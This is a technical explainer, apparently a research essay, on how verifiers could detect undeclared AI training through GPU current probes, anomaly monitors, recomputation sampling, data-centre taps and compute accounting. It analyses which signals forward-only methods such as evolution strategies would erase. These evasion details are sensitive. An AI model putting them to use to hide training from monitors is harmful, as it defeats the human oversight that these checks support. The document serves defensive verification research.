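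They tested four disguises, each of which slowed training by 28% to 69%. With each disguise left out of the training data in turn, the classifier recognised at least 99% of recordings for three of them and 48% to 88% for the hardest. Gargiulo and Kulp then added a rule that looks for the dip in current during an optimizer update. It measures the depth of the dip as

1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average of the current) / (median current)

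The result is close to 0 if the current stays steady and close to 1 if the chip briefly goes almost quiet. The rule also checks that most of the remaining signal lies at low frequencies, which separates an update from an idle moment. With this rule, detection of the hardest disguise rose to at least 98%.

The inference recordings in this study are unusual because each model ran forward passes on training-sized batches and generated no text. A model's training and inference recordings therefore differ mainly in whether a backward pass and an optimizer update follow the forward pass. This isolates the traces of ordinary training well, but it also means the classifier learned to label forward passes alone as inference. It would probably give forward-only training the same label unless the weight changes were visible in the recording.

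### Flagging whatever is undeclared

Kimpson took the opposite approach and tested a signature check, which needs no examples of training. The test used 23.4 hours of current recordings from one H200, and the AI work all came from a small language model with 168 million weights. The declared work was reading prompts (prefill), generating tokens (decode) and idling. The check works as follows:

1. Record the declared work and calculate 25 features for each five-second window.
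2. Fit an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the windows at random values of the features. A window that ends up alone after only a few splits is unusual.
3. Set a threshold that 5% of windows in separate recordings of declared work exceed.
4. Monitor the chip, and raise an alarm when three of five successive windows exceed the threshold.

The check flagged at least 99.9% of training windows, including those where the training was disguised in any of five ways. It also detected all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson mixed into declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was active for only half an hour of that time, so the false-alarm rate for a busy inference service is still uncertain.

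The monitor depends on its reference recordings. When they left out idling, it was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. A verifier would notice those false alarms, but a corrupted reference is more dangerous because it could go unnoticed. If the chip was training while the verifier recorded the reference, the monitor could later miss hidden training and still raise no alarm on declared work. Kimpson recommends that verifiers witness the recordings and regularly test the monitor with known training. The test run has to resemble the work an operator might hide, because a monitor with a corrupted reference can still catch obvious training while missing subtler cases.

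An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. The check flagged every window of a run that computed gradients but discarded every update, and it was in alarm for 99.8% of the time the chip spent on undeclared non-AI work. This helps detect unfamiliar training methods, since the verifier doesn't have to know what they look like.

### Other detectors

*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, a study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, also fits a model to one kind of work, in this case training, using power recordings from the training of Llama models. Training runs of Qwen, another family of language models, were close to this reference, while inference and the training of an image classifier were further away. BERT, an older type of language model, was near the boundary. Such a verifier could help confirm that declared training is taking place. It is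 less suitable for finding undeclared training by an unfamiliar method, because that training would probably fall outside the reference, as inference does.

Saleh K. Monfared and colleagues send the GPU puzzles and time its answers, rather than relying on the GPU's own readings. Some puzzles occupy the arithmetic units, and others need fast access to random data that the verifier has placed in the GPU's memory. Other work on the GPU delays the answers. On an older Nvidia GPU, a language model with 7 billion weights caused a longer delay than one with 1.1 billion. Both models were running inference, so the experiment measured how busy the GPU was and didn't test whether the method can recognise training. Forward-only training should delay the answers about as much as equally heavy inference does.

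The facility meter proposed by Kimpson and colleagues detected at least 96% of simulated training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It only needs to read the power twice a second. Of the eight disguises they simulated, only one kind often worked, and over a full day the meter still caught at least 87% of the runs that used it. In small training tests, that disguise required between about two and nearly four times as much computation. The study does not cover training whose rhythm lies outside the range the meter searches, or training without synchronised steps.

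### Every disguise used gradients

Every disguised training run in the studies by Rahman and Tajdari, Gargiulo and Kulp, and Kimpson used gradients. Rahman and Tajdari also examined nine forward-only configurations of an image classifier, but these left out the weight update as well as the backward pass, so the network learned nothing. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have recorded a forward-only training run and tested a detector on it.

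Any assessment therefore has to infer the likely signals from how the methods work. The table lists these inferred signals for a model with 8 billion two-byte weights. It covers only methods that perturb the weights and measure the result, since local learning rules still leave most of the usual traces.

| Signal | Backpropagation with Adam | ES that perturbs the stored weights | EGGROLL | Inference |
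|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic per weight for each token processed | 6 FLOP | 2 FLOP | Slightly over 2 FLOP | 2 FLOP |
| Memory, without intermediate values or caches | 128 gigabytes | Slightly over 16 gigabytes | Slightly over 16 gigabytes | 16 gigabytes |
| Exchange between copies of the model | 16 gigabytes of gradients per update | Scores, and in some systems 16 gigabytes of weights per update | Scores, and in some systems 16 gigabytes of weights per update | None |
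| Changes to the stored weights | Once per update | Up to twice per member of the population, then the update | Once per update | Only when loading a model |

### Signals that would probably disappear

Training without a backward pass would run one forward pass after another, so a detector could no longer identify it by looking for a forward pass followed by about twice as much arithmetic.

Gradient traffic would disappear too, leaving only the scores and, in some systems, occasional transfers of the new weights. Kaya and Hashemi's 14-billion-weight run made one update every nine minutes, so such transfers would be about a thousand times less frequent than the all-reduce in the earlier example of ordinary training. One copy would also send the weights to all the others, whereas every copy contributes to an all-reduce.

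If training no longer produced gradient traffic, only verifiers with access to the site would lose evidence. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which compares ways of enforcing international AI agreements, points out that this traffic stays on the internal network and is invisible from outside. Intelligence agencies watching the site's external connections therefore already cannot see it.

Some proposed restrictions on the internal network would also be less effective against ES. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes putting a model's early layers on some chips and its later layers on others, and allowing data to flow only from the early layers to the later ones. This would block the error signals of backpropagation, but the forward passes of ES flow in the permitted direction, and only its very small scores would have to return. A rule that blocked even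 these would also interfere with ordinary inference, because the early layers need each new token before the model can produce the next one.

A lack of gradient traffic does not mean that an operator has given up backpropagation, because low-communication methods such as DiLoCo also reduce this traffic. In the thousand-chip example, copies of the model that synchronised after every 500 updates would exchange data about once every four minutes instead of twice a second. But each chip would still run backward passes and optimizer updates, so a probe on its power cable should still detect the training. With ES, the detector would lose both the signals inside the chip and those on the network.

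### Signals that would become weaker

Memory use would be much less informative. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier uses how much memory use changes in the first 30 seconds and how soon it levels off. Sarkar and colleagues ran their ES training with the serving software vLLM, which they set to use up to 90% of each GPU's memory. An ordinary inference server with the same setting would probably show similar memory use from the start, whatever it was computing.

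The threefold difference in energy per token would also disappear. This may affect Rahman and Tajdari's classifier less than their emphasis on energy suggests. The version they propose for deployment first decides whether the work is machine learning and then whether it is training. The second decision is based on how the readings change over time rather than on absolute power levels, but ES would change those patterns too.

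Power draw is a poor guide even to how much computation a GPU is doing. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate that in the worst case a power meter alone cannot rule out hidden computation exceeding the GPU's entire capacity at the declared precision.

A verifier might also measure arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it fetches from memory. Rahman and Tajdari tested whether this measure alone could identify training. On an H100, they ran 286 configurations that involved no training, and 101 of them (35%) fell within the range typical of training. Prompt reading with 32-bit numbers matched training almost exactly, while token generation was limited by memory and had a much lower intensity. They chose the 286 configurations to look for difficult cases, so 35% is not an estimate of the false-alarm rate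 in a real data centre.

The test shows that a chip can stay in the training range without a backward pass. Forward-only training on a fixed text would probably fall in that range. This would help the verifier very little, because so much permitted inference falls there too.

### Weight updates and synchronised rounds

Every training method must change the weights, and these changes may be the most useful remaining trace. *DART-ES* (2026), a method for fine-tuning language models, perturbs the stored weights layer by layer for each member of the population, scores the resulting answers, and then restores the weights. With a population of 30 on one GPU, perturbing and restoring alone would rewrite the weights 60 times per round, whereas an inference server normally writes them only when it loads a model.

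Each rewrite of the 8-billion-weight model would take an H100 about 10 milliseconds if memory speed were the only limit. An Adam update takes nearly 40 milliseconds just to fetch its 128 gigabytes. Gargiulo and Kulp's rule averages the current over 20 milliseconds, so a dip that lasted only 10 would look about half as deep. Generating the random numbers would lengthen the rewrite and might also make the dip shallower. A verifier could shorten the averaging period to catch such short dips, but would then have to measure the false alarms again.

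EGGROLL would leave a different trace. With a population of 8,192, its one update per round would take about a third of a second of matrix multiplication on each chip. This keeps the arithmetic units busy, so power would probably stay high, and a rule based on a deep dip in power might miss the update.

Updates may also be too rare for detectors that examine a few seconds at a time. Kaya and Hashemi's run made one update for every hundred or so five-second windows. Every training recording in Gargiulo and Kulp's study contains at least one complete optimizer update, and Kimpson counted a window as training only if it contained one. Both studies' detection rates therefore don't apply to the windows without an update, about 99% of such a run, in which the chips only evaluate perturbed models.

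The rounds could be visible in power use across many chips. An ordinary inference server starts new requests as soon as it finishes old ones, but ES needs the scores of the whole population before it can update the weights. Chips that finish early therefore have to wait for the longest answers unless the operator gives them other work. If they wait, power would fall gradually toward the end of each round and then rise on all the chips at once.

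The facility meter might not recognise this pattern. Kimpson and colleagues search for rhythms of 0.3 to 1.7 cycles a second, and a nine-minute round repeats at about 0.002 cycles a second. A larger cluster would shorten the rounds, but no round could be shorter than the time it takes to write the longest answer. The researchers note that a verifier could search for slower rhythms by analysing longer stretches of data. Training on short, fixed texts could have much faster rounds, some of which might fall within the present search range.

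### Reading prompts without users

When ES scores a model on fixed text, almost all the computation goes into processing input. The model processes whole passages at once, as a chatbot does with a prompt, but never generates an answer. An ordinary chatbot service does both, and its load varies as users come and go. Weeks of steady input processing that served no users would therefore look suspicious, and a forward-only pretraining run would need a great deal of it.

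Kimpson's results suggest that a signature check could detect this. The check flagged every window of prompt reading when the reference contained none, but only one window in 170 once the reference included it. Those windows were also used to fit the check, so the result may be too favourable, but it shows how much the check depends on what the operator has declared.

Operators can have good reasons to declare such work. Some inference services use separate groups of chips for reading prompts, and companies process large batches of text offline, for example to evaluate a model. Kimpson and colleagues warn that both may produce a rhythm like that of training. If the declaration covers such work, the verifier would have to distinguish forward passes with fixed weights from those with perturbed weights. No study has tested whether the current differs between the two.

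A classifier's alarm would not necessarily show that training was taking place. Kimpson fitted two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier to their published recordings and applied them to declared prompt reading. The version fitted to ordinary work labelled 2.4% of the windows as training, while the version that had also seen disguised training labelled all of them as training. The second version might flag forward-only training, but it would also flag legitimate inference.

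Post-training would be harder to detect by this sign. When ES improves a model's reasoning, the chips spend most of their time generating answers, which resembles a permitted batch job such as answering a long list of questions or producing synthetic data. Forward-only methods already work well for post-training, so their most practical use is also the one that looks most like ordinary inference. The verifier would have to rely mainly on the weight updates and the synchronised rounds.

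### The missing experiment

A first test would not need much equipment. Kimpson's study used one GPU and a small model, and the recordings and code are public. Both studies with a current probe used an H200 hosted by the company Amodo Design. Researchers could add the nine built-in readings to the same setup and record the following with one model:

1. Ordinary inference, including prompt reading, token generation, large batch jobs and the simultaneous use of many LoRA adapters.
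2. Forward passes with perturbed weights but no lasting update.
3. Working forward-only training, on both fixed text and generated answers, with one method that rewrites the stored weights and one that uses low-rank corrections as EGGROLL does.
4. Training with backpropagation on the same data.

Comparing the perturbed forward passes with ordinary inference would show whether the perturbations leave a trace, and comparing them with the forward-only training runs would isolate the trace of the update. The researchers should also check that each forward-only run improves the model, since detecting a run that doesn't would be of little interest. The inference recordings should include many adapters being served at once, because this involves nearly the same calculation as EGGROLL. A detector that flagged both could not distinguish a training run from an ordinary service with many customers.

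The researchers should first test the existing classifiers unchanged. They could then retrain them with some forward-only recordings added to the training data, and test them on a forward-only method they had not seen. They should test the signature check with a reference that contains only idling and token generation, then add prompt reading, and finally add batch jobs and adapters. The recordings should last for hours and include the long intervals between updates. The main result should be the share of whole runs that each detector catches at a fixed false-alarm rate, with false alarms measured on declared work from days outside the reference.

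If the signature check still detected forward-only training with the broadest reference, verifiers could use it without knowing which algorithm an operator might choose. If it worked only with the narrow reference, an agreement would have to limit the kinds of inference that operators may run, or require further checks. If it failed even with the narrow reference, measuring the current of a single chip would not be enough to detect such training.

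The next stage would need a server with eight GPUs and then several connected servers, because a single GPU has no other copies to exchange scores or weights with and cannot show whether many chips pause together. Researchers could record the network traffic and the power of the whole installation at the same time, and test whether searching the facility meter's readings for slower rhythms reveals the rounds.

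Even after such an experiment, verifiers would need forward-only training runs to test the monitor. Kimpson's advice to test with work that resembles what an operator might hide applies here too, and an ordinary training run would be a poor substitute because its backward pass makes it much easier to detect.

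## Which checks work whatever the training algorithm?

A verifier can check whether the chips did exactly what their operator declared, without having to recognise training. Re-running a random sample of declared computations should reveal a model whose weights differ from the declared ones, however the operator changed them. But this works only for computations that leave a record. To find unrecorded work, the verifier has to monitor what enters and leaves the data centre and account for the time its chips were busy. Forward-only pretraining needs so much computation that it would be hard to fit into the unexplained time, but a small post-training run could fit easily.

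### Re-running a random sample

A recomputation check needs a record that the operator cannot alter afterwards. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how rival countries could keep such a record without showing each other their secrets. The AI servers sit inside a closed perimeter, and all traffic in or out passes a network tap. The procedure works as follows:

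1. The tap calculates hashes of the traffic. A hash is a short code computed from data, and finding other data with the same hash is practically impossible.
2. The operator and the verifier both receive the hashes. The operator recalculates them to make sure that the tap has sent out nothing else.
3. The operator stores the traffic and writes a manifest that says which computation each part belongs to.
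4. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random. The operator must supply the matching data, together with the model's weights and the settings needed to repeat the computation.
5. Isolated computers inside the operator's facility, each trusted by a different party, compare the data with the hashes and re-run the computation.
6. The computers release a short verdict, but only if they all agree on it.

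If the data is missing or does not match its hash, the operator fails the check. If the re-run gives a different output, the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault, so someone has to investigate.

Re-running a large model takes fast AI chips, which a government may not trust if a rival could have tampered with them. In Cankaya's design, a very simple trusted computer sends such a chip the inputs but not the declared output, then compares the chip's output with the declared one itself. A compromised chip can't fake a match because it has no copy of the declared output.

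### Why perturbed weights give the wrong output

Suppose an operator declares that its chips are running a fixed model but uses them for evolution strategies (ES). The recorded outputs then come from perturbed copies of the model. In the earlier EGGROLL example, the original matrix turned the input (1, 1) into (3, 7), and the perturbed matrix turned it into (3.3, 6.7). Re-running the computation with the declared matrix would give (3, 7) and reveal the mismatch. In a language model, such differences change the probabilities of the next tokens. Even with the same random numbers for choosing tokens, a perturbed copy will usually choose a different token eventually, and the rest of the answer then diverges.

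The mismatch also tends to grow during training, because each update changes the weights again and training is meant to change the model's behavior. The check compares outputs, so it doesn't depend on whether the operator used backpropagation or another algorithm.

An honest re-run can also give slightly different numbers. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. If a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 and then adding another 4 gives 1,000, but adding the two fours first gives 1,010. If the verifier tolerates such differences, a very small perturbation might also pass.

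Very small perturbations are of little use when scores depend on written answers, because copies that write the same tokens get the same score. The problem is more serious when ES measures the loss on a fixed text, since the loss can change even when a perturbation is too small to alter any token.

Cankaya argues that verifiers can do without this tolerance. If the operator records the type of chip, the exact weights, the software, how the model is divided between chips, and the number of inputs processed together, the verifier can reproduce the rounding exactly. Cankaya has demonstrated this replay for a model with 4 billion weights, using software not yet optimised for speed. Since different computations can still produce the same tokens, Cankaya also suggests recording hashes of the model's intermediate values. Under exact replay, even a tiny perturbation would change the hashes.

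But a successful re-run only confirms that the declaration was accurate, and the agreement may still prohibit the declared work. An EGGROLL perturbation has the same form as a LoRA adapter, and a service with many customers may declare thousands of adapters. Recomputation alone could not distinguish the perturbations from customers' adapters. An agreement would therefore have to restrict which weights and adapters operators can declare. One of the possible rules in Cankaya's draft is a whitelist of AI systems that operators may run.

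A forward-only training run is relatively easy to check if the operator declares it. The verifier can rebuild each update from the seeds and scores, then re-run some of the perturbed copies to confirm their scores.

### How many computations to check

If the verifier re-runs each recorded computation with probability p, and k of the records are false, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

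EGGROLL's run on school mathematics problems produced about 2.1 million answers if each of its 260 updates used a full batch of 8,192. The table shows the chance that the verifier catches at least one of them, assuming that the operator recorded them all as ordinary inference and that every false record fails when the verifier re-runs it.

| Share of records checked | After one update | After ten updates | After the whole run |
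|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 56% | 99.97% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.8% | 7.9% | 88% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.08% | 0.8% | 19% |

The check can work even if it often misses a small perturbation. If only one false record in ten fails the re-run, p is effectively ten times lower, but a verifier who checks one record in 10,000 would still be almost certain to catch the whole run.

Cankaya considers a fleet of 200,000 GPUs that answers 17 billion requests a day. If the verifier checks about 11,000 of those requests, or one in 1.6 million, and none fails, they can be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the requests were false. But 0.028% is about 4.8 million requests a day, more than twice the number in the entire EGGROLL run. The verifier would have a 74% chance of catching a run the size of EGGROLL's. Sampling is therefore much better at ruling out large hidden runs than small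 ones.

These checks need only a small share of the fleet's computing power. Cankaya estimates that 100 GPUs, or 0.05% of the fleet, could produce 11,000 zero-knowledge proofs a day for a model with 13 billion weights. These cryptographic proofs show that a result is correct without revealing anything else about the data. They would replace the isolated computers, but they cannot yet reproduce the rounding of ordinary AI chips. Cankaya aims for the whole system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

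False alarms could be a bigger problem. If technical faults caused 0.1% of re-runs to fail, 11,000 checks a day would produce 11 false alarms. Cankaya warns that an agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every fault as a violation, but that operators could pass off real violations as faults if the verifier was too lenient. Secrecy is another concern, because the auditing computers handle the operator's weights and its customers' data. Guards would have to watch these computers and the taps.

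### Recording what enters and leaves

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing taps at the boundary of a whole data centre. The proposed gateway hashes all data that enters or leaves. It also overwrites the parts of each network packet that could hold a hidden message, and releases packets on a fixed schedule so their timing can't carry one. Simple optical splitters give each side a copy of what the other side's equipment sends, so neither has to trust the other's chips.

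The design is meant for data centres with 100,000 or more AI chips, but the group had tested it only in a software simulation. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The operator would have to store all the data behind the hashes for as long as the agreement requires.

The gateway is meant to stop the operator from getting the results of hidden work out of the data centre. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that it does not directly prevent the work itself. Once a model and a set of questions are inside, perturbed copies of the model can write answers, a program can score them, and the chips can update the weights without sending anything across the boundary. The gateway would record no sign of this, or of ordinary training in the same building.

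However, the operator would eventually want to use the trained model. If they served it to customers from the same data centre, its answers would pass through the gateway, and a re-run with the declared weights should give different answers. They would have to export the model to use it elsewhere.

Cankaya and colleagues expect nearly all useful results to be far too large for the slow hidden channels that remain. This is true of a complete model, which occupies 14 gigabytes if it has 7 billion two-byte weights. But the operator could send out a model trained with ES as just the seeds and scores, which would take up only about 0.2 megabytes for EGGROLL's 260 updates. An agreement's limit on hidden traffic therefore cannot be based on model size alone. The largest remaining channel that Cankaya and colleagues identify could carry up to 40 megabits a second out of a cluster with 200,000 GPUs.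 They expect exact replay to close most of it, so the gateway depends on recomputation too.

Taps around smaller groups of chips would reveal more. Cankaya suggests a perimeter around every few hundred chips used for inference. If an ES run used several groups, its scores would have to cross a tap, and the operator would have to explain the traffic. Broadcasting the new weights after each update would be much more conspicuous.

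### Accounting for chip time

If hidden work never crosses a tap, the verifier can still compare the work the operator declared with the most the chips could have done. Suppose a thousand chips can each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, or 3.5 × 10²² FLOP a day together, and the logs for one day record 1.5 trillion tokens processed with an 8-billion-weight model. That takes 2.4 × 10²² FLOP. The remaining 1.1 × 10²² FLOP could be idle time or hidden work. That much computation would be enough for 19 training runs like EGGROLL's on a model with 14 billion weights.

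The gap may also have an innocent explanation, because memory speed often limits token generation. Cankaya therefore proposes simulating how much of the chips' memory, memory bandwidth and arithmetic capacity the declared work would use, and comparing the result with the chips' actual output.

The verifier could also fill all the free memory with random data, leaving no room for another model, and test whether the data is still there. Filling the fast memory of a few hundred chips would take tens of minutes. This check would restrict EGGROLL less than backpropagation, because EGGROLL needs little memory beyond the model.

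A more direct approach is to estimate the amount of arithmetic from outside. A researcher tested this on two linked Nvidia V100 GPUs, an older type of AI chip, with the formula

F = (E − E_data − E_overhead) / e

F is the number of operations, E is the energy the chips used above their idle level, E_data is the energy for moving data, E_overhead covers fixed overheads, and e is the energy per operation. The researcher recorded 88 kinds of training job ten times each, used two thirds of them to set the constants, and tested the estimator on the rest. Over 200 random splits, the median error was 15.1%. It fell to 12.9% with power readings alone and to 10.4% with a small neural network in place of the formula. The researcher's most effective attempt to mislead the estimator raised the median error to about 25%. In the worst case, the estimate was 41% too low.

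All the jobs imitated ordinary pretraining, with backward passes and gradient exchange, so the calibration may not carry over to forward-only training. It might carry over to ES on fixed texts, where the chips also spend most of their time on large matrix multiplications, but probably not to ES that generates answers. Generating tokens uses a lot of energy to fetch weights and does relatively little arithmetic, so the estimator would overcount operations. Ordinary inference would cause the same error, so the verifier would have to calibrate the estimator separately for each kind of work. Even an exact count would not show how many of the operations were for training.

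If a verifier's estimate for a fleet of 200,000 chips were 10% too low, the verifier would overlook 20,000 chip-years of work each year, enough for five ordinary frontier runs of 4,000 chip-years each. A forward-only run that needed 180 times as much chip time would take about 35 years to finish unnoticed. Accounting is therefore a much stronger safeguard against forward-only pretraining than against ordinary pretraining. It is less effective against forward-only post-training, which would take only about ten weeks of the overlooked chip time, even with the tenfold penalty considered earlier.

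Tamper-resistant counters inside the chips would count operations in both forward and backward passes. Ansari describes a design that would add thousands of small security blocks to a chip and take up less than 1% of the area of an Nvidia H100. The H100 already has performance counters, but they were made for debugging, and software can access them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure mechanisms of this kind would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to deploy widely enough. O'Gara and colleagues write that such hardware would have to resist physical attacks, possibly by states, and avoid leaking the chip owner's data.

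### How the rules count forward passes

Counting operations is of little use if the rules leave out forward passes. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell developers to count, as a general rule, all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities, including any that contributes directly to changes in its parameters. The forward passes in ES should therefore count, because they provide the scores that determine each update.

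In the guidelines' examples, developers who generate private synthetic data for training must count the computation for samples they discard, which suggests that computation for low-scoring copies counts too. Developers may leave out purely diagnostic work, such as model evaluations. ES consists largely of evaluations, but it uses their results to change the weights, so they are not purely diagnostic.

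The guidelines' shortcut for large language models, C ≈ 6PD, assumes a backward pass for every token, and ES has none. If D includes every token that every copy processes, the result is three times the true figure. Counting each text only once per step can make the result too low, by a factor of about 22,000 for EGGROLL's largest pretraining run. In one of its calculations, the Commission counts the same text again each time the model processes it, which supports the higher figure.

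Developers can also use a formula based on hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Multiplying the number of chips by the training time in seconds, each chip's peak speed and the average share of that speed in use gives an estimate of training compute for any algorithm. Developers may choose their estimation method as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) explicitly covers forward-only training. Its draft agreement defines a training run as any process that optimizes an AI's parameters "using gradient-based or other search/learning methods". Above the lowest threshold, developers may use only techniques on an approved list, and inspectors check the training code. The definition does not cover methods that improve only a model's prompt, because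 they leave its parameters unchanged.

The table compares the two sets of rules. The EU figures come from the European Commission's *General FAQ* and Ansari.

| | EU rules | Draft agreement of Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | 10²³ FLOP as one sign of a general-purpose model; 10²⁵ FLOP for extra duties | Approval above 10²² FLOP; ban above 10²³ for post-training and 10²⁴ for any training |
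| Low-precision arithmetic | Every operation counts equally | The higher of the actual count and its 16-bit equivalent |
| Source of the figures | The developer's own estimate | Reports to an international body, with inspections and chip monitoring |

Because these rules count operations, they restrict inefficient methods more tightly. If ES needed 180 times as many operations as backpropagation to produce the same model, the most it could produce under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would be a model that backpropagation could produce with 5.6 × 10²¹ FLOP.

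But the limits do not cover small post-training runs. EGGROLL's run on a 14-billion-weight model took about 5.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, an eighteenth of the draft agreement's lowest threshold. A run with the same number of answers and updates on a 100-billion-weight model would take about 3.9 × 10²¹ FLOP. The draft agreement would allow both runs without approval, so the operator would not need to hide them.

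### Chips the verifier doesn't know about

The technical checks work only on chips that the verifier has found. Scher and colleagues would require operators to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into declared facilities. They consider data centres with 100,000 chips easy to find, and those with 10,000 probably easy too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

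Forward-only training makes small sites easier to combine, because they can exchange scores over ordinary internet connections. The draft agreement partly covers this, since its limit applies to chips in the same place, chips joined by fast links, and any chips "networked to perform workloads together". Scattered sites working on one ES run would therefore break the rule even if their connections were slow, but the verifier would still have to discover that they were working together.

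The number of sites would make a large run hard to hide. Forward-only pretraining with a 180-fold penalty would need about 44,000 sites of 16 chips running for a year. A post-training run of 4,000 chip-years would need 250 such sites for a year.
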